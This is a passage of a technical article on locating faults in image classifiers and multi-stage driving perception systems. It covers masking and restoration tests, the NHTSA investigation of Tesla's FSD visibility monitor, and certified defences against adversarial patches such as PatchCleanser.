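Even with groups, it can be hard to tell compensation from a unit that has no influence on the answer. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined 200 chest X-rays, many of which had text such as hospital labels in a corner. A transformer's attention heads calculate how much each token draws from the others, and the study looked for heads that favoured this text. In a transformer trained on ordinary photographs, one head gave the top-left corner more than twice as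 much attention as the centre in 123 of the X-rays. When they painted over the text with surrounding texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by 52% in those images and hardly changed in the rest. Using a grey patch instead drew more attention to the corner, so the choice of fill also affects what happens inside the network.

They then zeroed the same head in a classifier that had learned to diagnose chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the images where the head had favoured the corner and in 5.2% of the others. When they also zeroed two more suspicious heads, the diagnosis changed in 9.8% and 11.7% of the images, respectively. Neither difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

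Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other heads also carry the information about the text. That may be true, but they would have seen the same results if the classifier didn't use the text for its diagnosis. Painting over the text showed that the text affects where the head attends, not that the head affects the diagnosis. A direct test would be to paint over the text and record whether the diagnosis changes. If it does, some part of the network uses the text, and the search for other heads is worthwhile.

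Later layers can also undo an intervention by recalculating what the tester changed. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) replaced a vision transformer's internal signal for how far away things are. One layer after the replacement, 76% of the effect remained when the change was made in layer 8, but only 12% when it was made in layer 1. A weak result in an early layer may therefore mean that later layers overwrote the change.

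### Activations that later layers never receive

Khadka and colleagues call zero a natural reference value for internal units because it represents the absence of activation. This is reasonable for a feature map that is often inactive, but not for a unit whose value normally stays near 5. Later layers learned from its usual values, so a sudden zero may disturb them as a black patch disturbs the first layer. In a transformer, zeroing a token also differs from dropping it, because the zeroed token still takes a share of the attention.

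*Readout ≠ Recovery* (Juanico, 2026) shows how badly changing a model's internal activations can harm its performance, even on undamaged images. The task was to find a named object in a photograph and write the coordinates of a box around it. Juanico raised every activation below −0.5 to −0.5 in one layer of Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with 36 layers. In layer 32, this reduced the success rate from 59% to 13%, and only 22% of the replies still contained a readable box. In layer 34, the same change had almost no effect. The change in layer 32 may have produced values that the following layers couldn't process, so the collapse doesn't show that this layer is especially important for finding objects.

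Replacing a unit's activation with its average over many images, or with its value on an unrelated image, removes the unit's information less disruptively than setting the activation to zero. If zeroing makes the answer wrong but neither replacement does, the zero itself probably caused the failure. Restoration uses values that the network produced, but it combines clean activations from one component with damaged activations from the others. That mixture can also be unlike the network's normal activations, which may be why restoring some early parts of InternVL3-2B was harmful.

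### Carrying the answer without causing the error

A high *R* shows that a component can carry the missing information to the answer, but not that the component made the error. For example, if the tester restores the final class scores, *R* is 1 for every mask and every fault.

Juanico tested this difference by covering the named object with a patch of the image's average colour. At the model's last internal step, each token has 2,560 dimensions. Juanico ranked these dimensions by how much they contributed to the model's coordinate output on clean images, then restored the top 500 in the masked run. This recovered 10.6% of the lost performance, only slightly more than the 8.8% recovered by restoring 500 random dimensions. When the patch covered only 40% of the object's box, restoring the top 1,000 dimensions worked less well than restoring 1,000 random ones.

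Part of the recovery came from better-formatted replies rather than from finding the object. With the object masked, only 62% of the replies contained a readable box, and restoring any 500 dimensions raised this to about 97%. A tester should count formatting errors separately, or a component that fixes the format may seem to have restored the model's perception. The study has a single author and mainly concerns one model.

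To find the fault itself, the tester has to compare what a component receives with what it produces. In the bus example, the letters are still visible. If an early layer responds to them as it does on the clean image, but a later lettering map does not activate, the fault is probably between the two. If the early layer has already lost the letters, the later map is only passing on that loss. A token's position does not reliably show what it contains, because transformers move information between tokens. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes an experiment on a transformer that counts objects. Inserting the token of a second object into a run on an image with one object changed the count from one to two only when the token was inserted in an early layer.

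Finding a place where clean activations help also doesn't fix a deployed system, because it has no clean copy of the image. Piórczyński and colleagues instead tried shifting and rescaling the activations so that their averages and spreads matched those on clean images. The best version recovered only 9 to 15% of the lost accuracy. Even a small network trained on pairs of clean and corrupted images recovered at most a quarter.

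The same adjustment looked much better when judged by the activations instead of the answers. A simple classifier was trained to recognise the type of scene from the average of each image's tokens, a single list of numbers. Corruption reduced this classifier's accuracy from 94.5% to 57.6%, and adjusting the averaged activations raised it to 84.0%. The same kind of adjustment, applied to every token inside the models, recovered practically none of their lost accuracy on the questions. A debugger should therefore judge a repair by repeating the masking run on new images and measuring the system's own answers.

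## Finding the failing stage in a multi-stage perception system

Most stages of a driving system output something a tester can compare with the actual road, such as a list of nearby vehicles and their positions. This makes them easier to check than the layers of a classifier, which output long lists of numbers that mean little to a person.

Suppose a car approaches a stopped bus in fog and brakes too late. In a driving system made of separate programs, any of these stages could be responsible:

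| Stage | What it produces | What could go wrong in the fog |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Camera images, or a cloud of points from LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses | The bus is too faint to recognise |
| Visibility monitor | An estimate of whether the sensors still have a usable view, and an alert to the driver if they don't | It rates the view as good |
| Object detector | A box around each object in the current frame | It draws no box around the bus |
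| Tracker | Links between boxes in successive frames, which give each object a path and a speed | It deletes the bus after a few missed frames |
| Prediction | Each object's likely position over the next few seconds | It has the bus driving away |
| Planner | The car's own path and speed | It brakes too late for the distance left |

Unlike the other stages, the visibility monitor doesn't handle the boxes and paths, so a fault in it causes no errors in them. A tester who checks only the detector and the planner will miss the fault, which does harm when another stage is already failing and the driver doesn't know to take over.

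Some driving systems use a single network to turn images into steering commands, so they have no separate stages. A tester has to look for the fault inside the network, with the methods used for a classifier.

### Recording every stage or replacing one

One way to assign the failure is to degrade the input step by step and record what every stage produces. An invented car might give these results as the fog thickens:

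| Visibility | Frames in which the detector finds the bus | Frames in which the tracker has the bus | Car stops in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 100% | 100% | yes |
| 150 m | 90% | 100% | yes |
| 100 m | 70% | 95% | yes |
| 60 m | 55% | 40% | no |

The detector gets worse first, but at 150 metres the tracker compensates by continuing to track the bus through the frames the detector misses. At 60 metres the gaps are too long, so the tracker deletes the bus and needs several new boxes in a row before it confirms the bus again. It now does worse than the detector. The record shows the order in which the stages declined, but not whether the developer should improve the detector or make the tracker wait longer before deleting an object.

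The other way is to keep the fog and replace one stage's output with a correct one. If the car then stops in time, the error arose in that stage or an earlier one. This is the restoration test on a larger scale, except that the correct output can come from a person or a precise measurement instead of a clean run. The test can therefore also reveal a stage whose output is wrong even in clear weather.

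As in a restoration test, replacing a stage's output with the correct one removes that stage's errors and all earlier ones, so the tester has to compare neighbouring stages. If the car still hits the bus when the tracker receives correct boxes, but stops when the planner receives correct tracks, the tracker failed on good input. If correct boxes prevent the crash, the detector and the sensor remain possible causes, and the tester can ask people whether they can find the bus in the foggy image.

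### People in place of a person detector's stages

The best-known replacement experiments used human workers as the substitute. *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors* (Parikh and Zitnick, 2011) analyzed the stages of a program that found people in photographs. The program calculated features such as edges, used them to detect body parts (heads, torsos, legs), scored how closely the arrangement of the parts resembled a person, and removed duplicate boxes around the same person.

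Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, took over some of these jobs. To replace part detection, ten workers labelled each small patch as a head, torso, arm, hand, leg, foot, another part of a person or no person. They saw patches from all the photographs in random order, so they could not use the surroundings. To replace the arrangement stage, workers saw only a map of coloured blobs, one colour per body part, and decided whether the blobs formed a person. The blobs came from either other people's labels or the program's own part detector.

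Detectors were scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises when a detector finds more of the people with fewer false boxes. The all-machine version scored 0.71 on 50 photographs from a fairly easy collection, INRIA, and 0.46 on 100 from a harder one, PASCAL. On PASCAL, having people detect the body parts raised the score by as much as 0.24. Letting people use the whole image and remove duplicate boxes raised it by up to 0.15. Having people judge the arrangement of the parts made no consistent difference, so a developer would probably have gained little from building a better model of body layout.

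Part detection was thus the weakest stage, although the experiment didn't isolate it completely. A person who labels a patch also extracts features from it, and those features can't be passed to the program. Parikh and Zitnick limited people's advantage in extracting features by degrading the patches. People did about as well as before when the patches lacked colour or had low resolution. They did significantly worse, especially on PASCAL, when the patches contained only normalised gradients, which are close to what the program used. Some of the gain credited to part detection may therefore have come from better features. The photographs had also been rescaled so that all faces were the same size, so neither the human labellers nor the program had to search for people at different distances.

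### Fixing a captioning system by hand

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) turned the idea into a general procedure and tried it on a system that captioned photographs. A visual detector listed words for what it found, with a score for each. A language model, which never received the photograph, used the words to write 500 candidate captions. A reranker then compared the captions with the photograph and chose one.

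Workers first judged the captions for 1,000 photographs and found 57.8% satisfactory. Other workers then corrected one component's output at a time, the system ran on from there, and a further round of judging measured the change:

| Component | What the workers did | Improvement in the system |
|---|---|---|
| Visual detector | Added missing objects and activities, removed wrong ones | 18% |
| Language model | Deleted captions that were clumsy or made no sense | 3% |
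| Reranker | Chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions | 27% |

The designers had expected the visual detector to matter more than the reranker. The language model shows even more clearly why a component shouldn't be judged by its own errors. Workers rejected 25% of the top-ranked captions for their language or lack of common sense, but removing these captions barely improved the system.

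The reranker's fix is a good example of a fair replacement. Workers had to choose from the ten captions the system had already produced, so the 27% comes only from choosing better among them, not from repairing the earlier stages.

Fixing one component at a time has limits, as an example from the same study shows. The system captioned a photograph of a teddy bear and a cake "A blender sitting on top of a cake." The detector had listed a blender, but with a score of only 0.57. The language model had composed the sentence but ranked it 108th, and the reranker had moved it to the top. Nushi and colleagues call such components entangled and recommend testing fixes in combination, because fixing two components together may help where fixing either alone does nothing. The tester has to apply the earlier fix and rerun the system up to the later component before fixing that one, because the earlier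 fix changes the later component's input.

Correcting one stage's output can even make the final answer worse. For another photograph, the detector wrongly listed "computer", and the caption described a teddy bear on top of a computer. Workers corrected the list, which now included "glasses" with full confidence. The language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so the new caption added a person who wasn't in the photograph. The later component had been trained on the earlier one's usual output, including its mistakes. A stage may therefore still be faulty even if replacing its output doesn't fix the final answer.

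### Searching for the most likely failure

Human replacement works one photograph at a time. But trackers and prediction programs depend on a history of frames, and it may take a particular sequence of damaged frames to make them fail. Suppose fog hides the bus from the detector in one frame out of ten, independently, and the tracker deletes the bus after four misses in a row. The chance that a random run of four frames causes the failure is only 1 in 10,000.

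Adaptive stress testing looks for such sequences with reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves its choices through trial and reward. At each frame the program picks a disturbance *x_t*, and over many attempts it searches for the sequence that maximises

Σ_t log *p*(*x_t*), subject to the system failing,

where *p*(*x_t*) is the probability of that disturbance in real weather. Without the probability term, the program would learn to bury the scene in snow, which makes anything fail and teaches the developer nothing. With it, four ordinary misses in a row (probability 0.0001) beat a freak whiteout with a probability of one in a million. A reward for getting closer to failure, such as a growing error in the bus's position, guides the search before it has found its first failure.

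Delecki, Itkina and colleagues applied this to LiDAR in *How Do We Fail?* (2022). They simulated rain, snow and fog in recorded driving scenes and searched for failures of the tracker and of the prediction stage. The failures they found were more likely, and took smaller disturbances to cause, than those found by the methods they compared. To locate a fault, a tester can define failure separately for each stage and compare how much bad weather each one tolerates. The ranking of failures is only as accurate as *p*, though. Recorded scenes also don't change when the system makes a mistake, whereas in real driving a wrong path moves the car, so the next scan comes from a different place.

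### A car driving on damaged data

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, July 2026) measured how much that matters, using a Volkswagen Passat fitted with two driving systems. The car drove along a public street with parked cars and no lane markings. One system was a single network that steered from camera images. The other grouped neighbouring LiDAR points into boxes, treated the boxes as obstacles and planned a path around them.

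The researchers first applied 41 kinds of damage to the camera images and 31 to the LiDAR data in a 128-second recording. Then the car drove down a clear street at 20 km/h while a program simulated fog, added noise or removed points in the sensor data before it reached the driving system. The program had to keep up with the sensors, which ruled out some kinds of damage. These included two of the three most harmful kinds in the recording, both detailed snow simulations, which took more than 20 seconds per point cloud on average when the limit was 0.2 seconds.

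For the LiDAR system, the offline measure was retention, the share of the boxes found in undamaged data that the detector still found in damaged data. It was a poor guide to what happened on the street:

| Damage to the LiDAR data | Average retention | On the street |
|---|---|---|
| Random thinning of points, one version | 73.9% | Finished at the highest severity |
| Fewer laser beams | 75.1% | Finished at the lowest severity, collided at the two higher ones |
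| Noise added to single objects (Gaussian) | 93.6% | Collided at all three severities |
| Impulse noise over the whole scene | 96.5% | Failed at all three severities |
| Thinning of points, another version | 96.7% | Finished at the lowest severity, collided at the two higher ones |

The car got through the first case even though the detector lost a quarter of its boxes, but it collided in the last case, where the detector lost only about 3%. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that strong damage to the detector was neither necessary nor sufficient for the system to fail.

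#### How the two can come apart

The average detection rate doesn't show when the boxes went missing. On successful runs, the LiDAR system detected vehicles within five metres at least 94% of the time. The recording has five point clouds per second, and at 20 km/h the car covers 1.1 metres between two of them. A planner may hardly react if six frames in a hundred are missing one at a time, but if the six come in a row, the car travels 6.7 metres, more than its own length, as though the obstacle weren't there. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw vehicles vanish for a moment and reappear during the drives, and they suggest that the planner then kept changing its path instead of settling on one. They base this on watching the runs and on growing deviations from the normal path before several of the failures. They didn't run the obvious next experiment of replacing the flickering boxes with steady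 ones.

Retention also measures only lost boxes, not false ones. Noise can create clusters of points in empty space, and a detector that keeps every real car but adds a false one in the middle of the lane still has perfect retention. False detections could explain why some kinds of noise were so harmful on the street, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

When the detector does badly but the car still drives well, the vehicles it missed may have been far away or off the path. Planners also leave some margin around obstacles, which can absorb small detection errors. The detector's score counts a parked car 60 metres behind the same as one directly ahead, although the one behind is less likely to affect the drive.

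The individual rows call for some caution because most combinations of damage and severity had only about one drive, out of 119 in the whole street experiment. A single collision could be bad luck, particularly as the parked cars differed from day to day. The pattern across all the drives is more reliable. The rank correlation between lost retention and the failure rate, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation, was 0.40 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.61). Detector damage therefore carries some information about danger, but it identifies the worst cases poorly. Only two of the five most harmful settings offline were among the five most harmful on the street.

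The camera network gave a similar result. Its offline steering error had a correlation of 0.56 with its failure rate, and the two lists of five did not overlap. Raindrops caused a large error in the recording, but the car finished the route at the highest severity. A filter that removed coarse detail caused an error about an eighth as large, yet the car hit something after 96% of the route.

This network has no stages to replace, so the researchers retrained it on damaged images. The retrained network finished all 12 drives with a wet road, mud on the windscreen, low sun or raindrops, while the original finished one. Retraining achieved this without locating the fault, but the training and the test used the same street.

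### Asking what would have happened

After a crash, nobody can run the same drive again with a better tracker. Counterfactual fault diagnosis replaces the rerun with a calculation. The investigator needs logs from the failed run and a model of how each stage's output depends on its input, and then works in three steps:

1. Use the logs to estimate the conditions of that particular run, such as how dense the fog was and which frames the detector missed.
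2. Keep those conditions, but set one stage to work correctly.
3. Calculate the later stages again and check whether the crash still happens.

If the crash disappears, the stage was a cause, meaning the crash would not have happened without that stage's fault. This is more specific than a failure rate, because a detector can be the worst component on average and still have played no part in a particular crash.

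Two faults can make the calculation misleading. Suppose the detector missed the bus and the brakes were also set to respond too late. Correcting only one of these faults doesn't prevent the crash, so an investigator who corrects them one at a time will identify neither as a cause. The investigator also has to correct faults in pairs, just as a tester has to mask the wheels and the lettering together. A safeguard can create the opposite problem. If the detector misses the bus and the visibility monitor fails to warn the driver, correcting either fault may prevent the crash, and the investigator will then identify both as causes. This doesn't establish which one the manufacturer should have fixed.

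Step 3 is also harder than it looks because a car that brakes earlier reaches each later point on the road at a later time, so the recorded images no longer match what its cameras would have received. The investigator then needs a simulation, and can mistake an error in the simulation for an effect of the repair.

### How several sensors can hide the faulty one

Many cars combine cameras with radar or LiDAR, so that one sensor can make up for another. This makes the car safer and the fault harder to find. A common way to combine two distance estimates *d*₁ and *d*₂ is to weight each by how precise it normally is:

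*d* = (*d*₁/σ₁² + *d*₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

where σ is a sensor's typical error. Suppose the bus is 50 metres away. The radar, with a typical error of 1 metre, gives 50. The camera, with a typical error of 2 metres, has developed a fault and gives 70. The combined estimate is (50 + 17.5) / 1.25 = 54 metres. A tester who checks only this number finds a small error and no reason to suspect the camera. If the radar later drops out, the error jumps from 4 metres to 20, and the radar gets the blame because it was the last thing to change.

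To look for a faulty sensor, the tester can record each sensor's estimate before the system combines them. If two estimates disagree, at least one is wrong, but the tester can't tell which. With a third, the tester can identify the faulty estimate as the one that disagrees with the other two, provided that the three sensors don't fail for the same reason. Some systems feed all the raw data into one network, so there are no separate estimates to record. In those systems, the tester can mask one sensor at a time and then pairs of them, looking for a sensor whose loss matters only when another is also masked.

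Disagreement between sensors has also been an argument for using fewer of them. Tesla stopped using radar in 2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying at the time that the cameras had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. This can happen, since a noisy sensor with too much weight makes the combined estimate worse. But the radar was also an independent check on the cameras. Without another type of sensor, the system has to detect from the images themselves that they have become unreliable.

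Jalopnik overstates LiDAR's robustness when it counters that fog, dust and glare have little effect on radar or LiDAR. The LiDAR-guided Passat collided at every severity of simulated fog, as it did with some other kinds of damage, although the fog simulation was simple and only deleted distant points at random and added false ones nearby.

### The investigation of Tesla's visibility monitor

Tesla's visibility monitor is now the subject of a case at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The case concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes but requires the driver to supervise it. Tesla introduced the monitor, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, when it began switching to cameras alone in mid-2021.

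NHTSA has alleged a defect but has not found one, and its allegation has become more specific since the case began. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, described the problem as a failure of "system engineering controls" to react properly to poor visibility, which could mean almost any stage of the system. In March 2026 the agency closed that evaluation and moved to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a step that often comes before a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) described the problem as a failure of the monitor to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), up from about 2.4 million in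 the preliminary evaluation.

#### The nine crashes

NHTSA has identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reported in March that the agency was also examining six more that may be connected. NHTSA wrote that in the crashes it had reviewed, FSD either didn't detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in all of which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

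On this account, at least two stages failed together. The detector or tracker lost the vehicle, and the monitor didn't alert the driver in time. Correcting either might have prevented a crash, so a counterfactual diagnosis would include both. The agency's choice to focus on the monitor is therefore partly a decision about responsibility. Every camera fails in dense enough fog, and a driver who is supposed to supervise the car can compensate only if they know the camera has failed. In its July letter, the agency suggests that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were expected to intervene.

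Nine crashes can't show how often the monitor fails, because drives in which it gave a timely alert leave no crash report. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes uniformly, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting.

#### What Tesla says

Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This counterfactual diagnosis is cautious, since an effect could range from preventing a crash to sounding an alert slightly earlier, and Tesla claims no effect for the other six.

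In April 2025 Tesla also announced "direct photon-counting", a way of processing the camera signal that it said eliminates degradation from glare. NHTSA had no information on when Tesla had deployed this, or in which cars, when it closed the preliminary evaluation. If Tesla's claim is right, the change would repair the sensor stage and make the monitor less important in glare. It wouldn't obviously help with fog or dust, which block light before it reaches the camera.

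Tesla's public statements have been bolder. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA lists 15 of them and asks whether each is accurate. They include a company post saying FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and a post by Musk saying it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla's website also states, in smaller print, that the driver must actively supervise FSD and that it doesn't make the car autonomous.

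#### Distances and seconds

The information request, a letter of 2 July 2026, asks for something close to a stress test of each stage. For every version of the system since 2020, Tesla must give the greatest distance at which its sensors detect an object, and the greatest at which they classify it, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Where a condition can vary in severity, Tesla must specify it, for example by giving the density of the fog. If Tesla has no such measurements, it must explain how it expects performance to change, and why.

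A car's detection distance limits how fast it can safely drive. Suppose a car takes half a second to react to what it detects and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. From 90 km/h, it needs about 65 metres to stop. If fog cuts the detection distance to 40 metres, it can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 69 km/h or less.

For the monitor, NHTSA asks for four time intervals: from an obscured area first coming into view to the system recognising it, from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage, from first detection to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement. An invented example shows why measuring accuracy alone would not be enough. A car is travelling at 90 km/h, and a fog bank comes into view eight seconds before the car would reach a stopped vehicle. The monitor recognises the fog after four seconds and alerts the driver one second later. This would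 usually count as a correct detection, but the driver has only three seconds, or 75 metres, left. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and the same braking, the car needs 90 metres to stop, so it hits the vehicle at about 48 km/h. An alert one second earlier would have left 100 metres, enough to stop.

NHTSA's letter also covers the drawbacks of alerting the driver earlier. A monitor computes a score from images and alerts the driver when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fog banks but produces more false alarms, which can brake the car for no reason and teach drivers to ignore the warning. NHTSA asks for the monitor's thresholds, its counts of correct alerts, false alarms and misses, and any trade-offs that Tesla observed when it reduced false detections. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime.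 A monitor can detect the fog in time and still fail if the driver doesn't notice the alert. NHTSA therefore also asks for Tesla's studies of the last of these intervals, between the alert and the driver's response, which is the only one that depends on a person.

These figures would come from the manufacturer. NHTSA (2026) focused the analysis on whether drivers get enough time to respond. An independent test could measure this on a closed track by degrading the camera images in steps and recording the detector, the monitor and the alert together.

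#### Since the letter

Tesla's answer was due on 12 August 2026. News coverage since then doesn't appear to include a public reply, a recall over visibility or an end to the investigation. Digital Trends still described the investigation as under way in October, in an article prompted by a crash on the 13th of that month. A Tesla had driven through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or established that poor visibility played any part, so the crash is not yet evidence about the monitor.

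In November Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to a first group of drivers. In the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla promises "25x better handling of safety critical cases" and improved speed in bad weather, but gives no detection distances in fog and no time from an obscured view to an alert. Slowing down in fog makes up for some of the time lost to a late alert, so the update could reduce crashes even if the monitor is no better. To find out whether the monitor improved, a tester would have to record the time of the alert separately from the speed of the car.

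## How debuggers and auditors judge the strength of a mechanism

A classifier that still labels a photograph correctly when most of it is masked may be robust or faulty. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) counted this accuracy as robustness in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, while Carter and colleagues counted it as a defect in their work on overinterpretation. Several differences between the two experiments help a tester decide what makes a mechanism strong.

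### Accuracy with most patches removed

Naseer and colleagues divided each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and set some to zero. In one version of the test they picked the patches at random, and in two others they targeted the foreground or the background. They told foreground from background with DINO, a separate transformer whose attention tends to concentrate on the main object.

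ResNet50 classified only 0.1% of the photographs correctly when a random half of the patches were masked. DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, classified 70% correctly under the same masking, and the larger DeiT-B classified 37% correctly with 90% of the patches masked. DeiT-B scored 81.7% on whole photographs and between 68% and 72% when the masks removed half of the foreground information or half of the background information.

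The black fill probably causes much of the gap between the two kinds of network. When Balasubramanian and Feizi used layer masking instead, ResNet-50 did about as well as DeiT-S at the same level of masking. The comparison is rough because the two teams cut up and masked the photographs separately.

The gap also shrank when Naseer and colleagues used a grid of only 16 large patches. They believe that masking large patches at high rates removes every useful cue, so every network fails. Reduced missingness bias may also contribute, since Jain and colleagues found less of it with large patches.

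*Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) repeats the test on vision-language models, most of which contain a vision transformer, and reports that they also perform fairly well. These models can answer many questions without any image, so a tester also needs to measure their score with every patch removed.

### Who chose the mask, and what it left visible

Carter and colleagues used a search to choose visible pixels that suited the tested network. When the pixels were chosen at random, the network did no better than guessing. Naseer and colleagues masked images at random, so the visible parts were not chosen to suit the transformers. A transformer that still recognizes images under these masks must be able to use cues in many parts of the picture.

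The visible parts were also very different. Masking 90% of the patches leaves about 20, and a patch 16 pixels wide can show an eye or some fur. Carter and colleagues left only scattered pixels, from which people could rarely name the object.

Part of the conflict remains open because Naseer and colleagues didn't test people on their masked photographs. The transformers' accuracy is ordinary robustness if people can recognise most of the objects, but otherwise the transformers may be relying on backgrounds or textures that have little to do with the object. The foreground masks don't settle which is true, because they left half of the foreground information in place.

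### Four questions about strength

A high score under masking is therefore only part of the evidence. A debugger or an auditor can ask four questions about a mechanism:

1. How much loss does it survive?
2. Is the evidence that survives relevant to the claim?
3. How many independent routes lead to the answer?
4. Does the result hold for the worst mask, or only for random ones?

The invented bus classifier shows why the answers can differ. Suppose the photograph has 49 patches, of which the wheels fill four and the lettering fills two. The classifier outputs "bus" as long as at least one of these six patches is visible.

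To measure survival, the tester masks *k* patches at random. The answer fails only if all six useful patches are among them, which has the probability

P(failure) = C(*k*, 6) / C(49, 6)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

| Patches masked | Random masks under which "bus" survives |
|---|---|
| 10 (20%) | 99.9985% |
| 25 (51%) | 98.7% |
| 39 (80%) | 76.7% |
| 44 (90%) | 49.5% |

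By this measure the classifier is very strong. Yet masking the six useful patches, which make up only 12% of the picture, makes it fail. Random testing is unlikely to reveal this, because the chance that at least one of 1,000 random ten-patch masks covers all six is about 1.5%.

Testing whether a classifier relies on relevant features requires a different test. Suppose the wheels have a hub that only city buses use, while the lettering is the name of the bus company, which also appears on its service vans. The tester shows the classifier photographs of the vans, and it classifies them as buses. The lettering predicts the label in the training photographs, but it isn't evidence that a vehicle is a bus. Masking the four wheel patches, 8% of the picture, doesn't change the classifier's output, even though it removes everything that distinguishes the bus from a van.

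The classifier can identify a bus from either its wheels or its lettering, but only the wheels support the claim that it recognises buses. The two routes also aren't fully independent, because the wheels and lettering both sit low on the bus, where a parked car can hide them together. When a tester counts routes by masking one sufficient subset and searching for another, it's worth checking whether a single ordinary event could remove both.

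The worst mask matters more when the threat is an attacker, who can look for the weakest spot, than when it is dirt on the lens. Where dirt lands doesn't depend on the classifier, so random masks of a realistic size and shape are a fair test. A search that finds no damaging mask is weak evidence that the system can withstand an attack, because a better search might find one.

### A guarantee against every small patch

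A certified defence replaces the search with a proof. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) defends a classifier against adversarial patches, which are printed stickers that an attacker designs to cause a wrong answer. The attacker may put anything on the sticker and place it anywhere in the picture. The defender doesn't know where it is but must estimate its maximum size in advance.

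The program prepares a set of masks such that at least one of them covers the whole sticker, wherever it is. For a sticker *p* pixels wide and masks that start *s* pixels apart, each mask has to be at least

*m* = *p* + *s* − 1

pixels wide. A sticker that sticks out on the right of one mask then falls entirely under a later one. Take a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and a sticker of 32 by 32, about 2% of the area. With six mask positions in each direction, the masks start 33 pixels apart and measure 64 by 64 pixels, and there are 36 of them.

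To classify a picture, the program masks it twice:

1. Apply each of the 36 masks separately and record the labels. If they all agree, output that label.
2. If they disagree, take each mask whose label differs from the majority, keep it in place, and add each of the 36 masks in turn. If all these runs give the same label as that mask did alone, output it.
3. If no mask passes step 2, output the majority label.

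The proof needs one condition, which Xiang and colleagues call two-mask correctness. The classifier must label the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 666 different pairs, counting each mask paired with itself, so a computer can check them all.

Suppose the attacker adds a sticker to a picture that meets the condition. Some mask covers the sticker completely, and the masked picture is then identical to the clean picture under the same mask, so its label is correct. The masks in step 1 therefore can't all produce the same wrong label.

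A wrong label can't pass step 2 either, because one of the second masks covers the sticker and produces the correct label, which breaks the agreement. If the majority is wrong, the mask that covers the sticker is in the minority, and every second mask added to it gives the correct label, so the program outputs that label before it reaches step 3.

With a vision transformer, the defended system classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly when set up for a 2% sticker, compared with 84.8% for the transformer alone. Xiang and colleagues also report certified accuracy, the share of test photographs that meet the condition:

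| Largest square sticker | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1% of the picture | 66.4% |
| 2% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 59.0% |
| 64 by 64 pixels (8%) | 46.1% |
| 112 by 112 pixels (25%) | 20.5% |

The best earlier defence had certified 26.0% against the 2% sticker. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to classifiers that assign several labels to one picture, and it still describes PatchCleanser as the leading certified defence for single labels.

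#### What the guarantee excludes

The certificate fails if the sticker is larger than the estimate or has a shape that no mask covers. Xiang and colleagues can prepare masks for more shapes, but certified accuracy then falls. On 500 photographs, certified accuracy was 68.2% for a square sticker covering 1% of the picture and 49.8% for any rectangular sticker of that area. It was 45.8% for two separate 1% stickers and 63.2% for a single sticker of the same total area. Fog and noise cover the whole picture, so no mask can remove them.

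A user also can't rely on the guarantee to determine whether a new picture is safe, because checking the condition requires the picture's correct label, which nobody has. An auditor can certify a labelled test set and treat the result as an estimate for similar pictures.

PatchCleanser's certificate settles how a classifier handles the worst mask in a stated family, but it does not show what evidence the classifier uses. A classifier that recognises polar bears by the snow could easily meet the certificate's condition, because two masks cover at most about 16% of the picture and leave plenty of snow visible.

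The protection is also slow. The version with 36 masks took 672 milliseconds per picture. A faster version with fewer, larger masks took 79 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy was only 44.3%.

### Hypothesis, repair and retest

A debugger uses the four questions to decide what to fix. Suppose a masking run suggests that the bus classifier relies on the company name. The debugger can then proceed in four steps:

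1. State a prediction that could turn out wrong. For example, masking the wheels and then the name will change the answer in most of 200 new photographs, while masking the wheels and an equal area of blank panel will not.
2. Run both tests with several fills.
3. Change one thing, such as adding buses without the name and vans with it to the training photographs, and retrain.
4. Repeat the test on photographs and masks that played no part in the first three steps.

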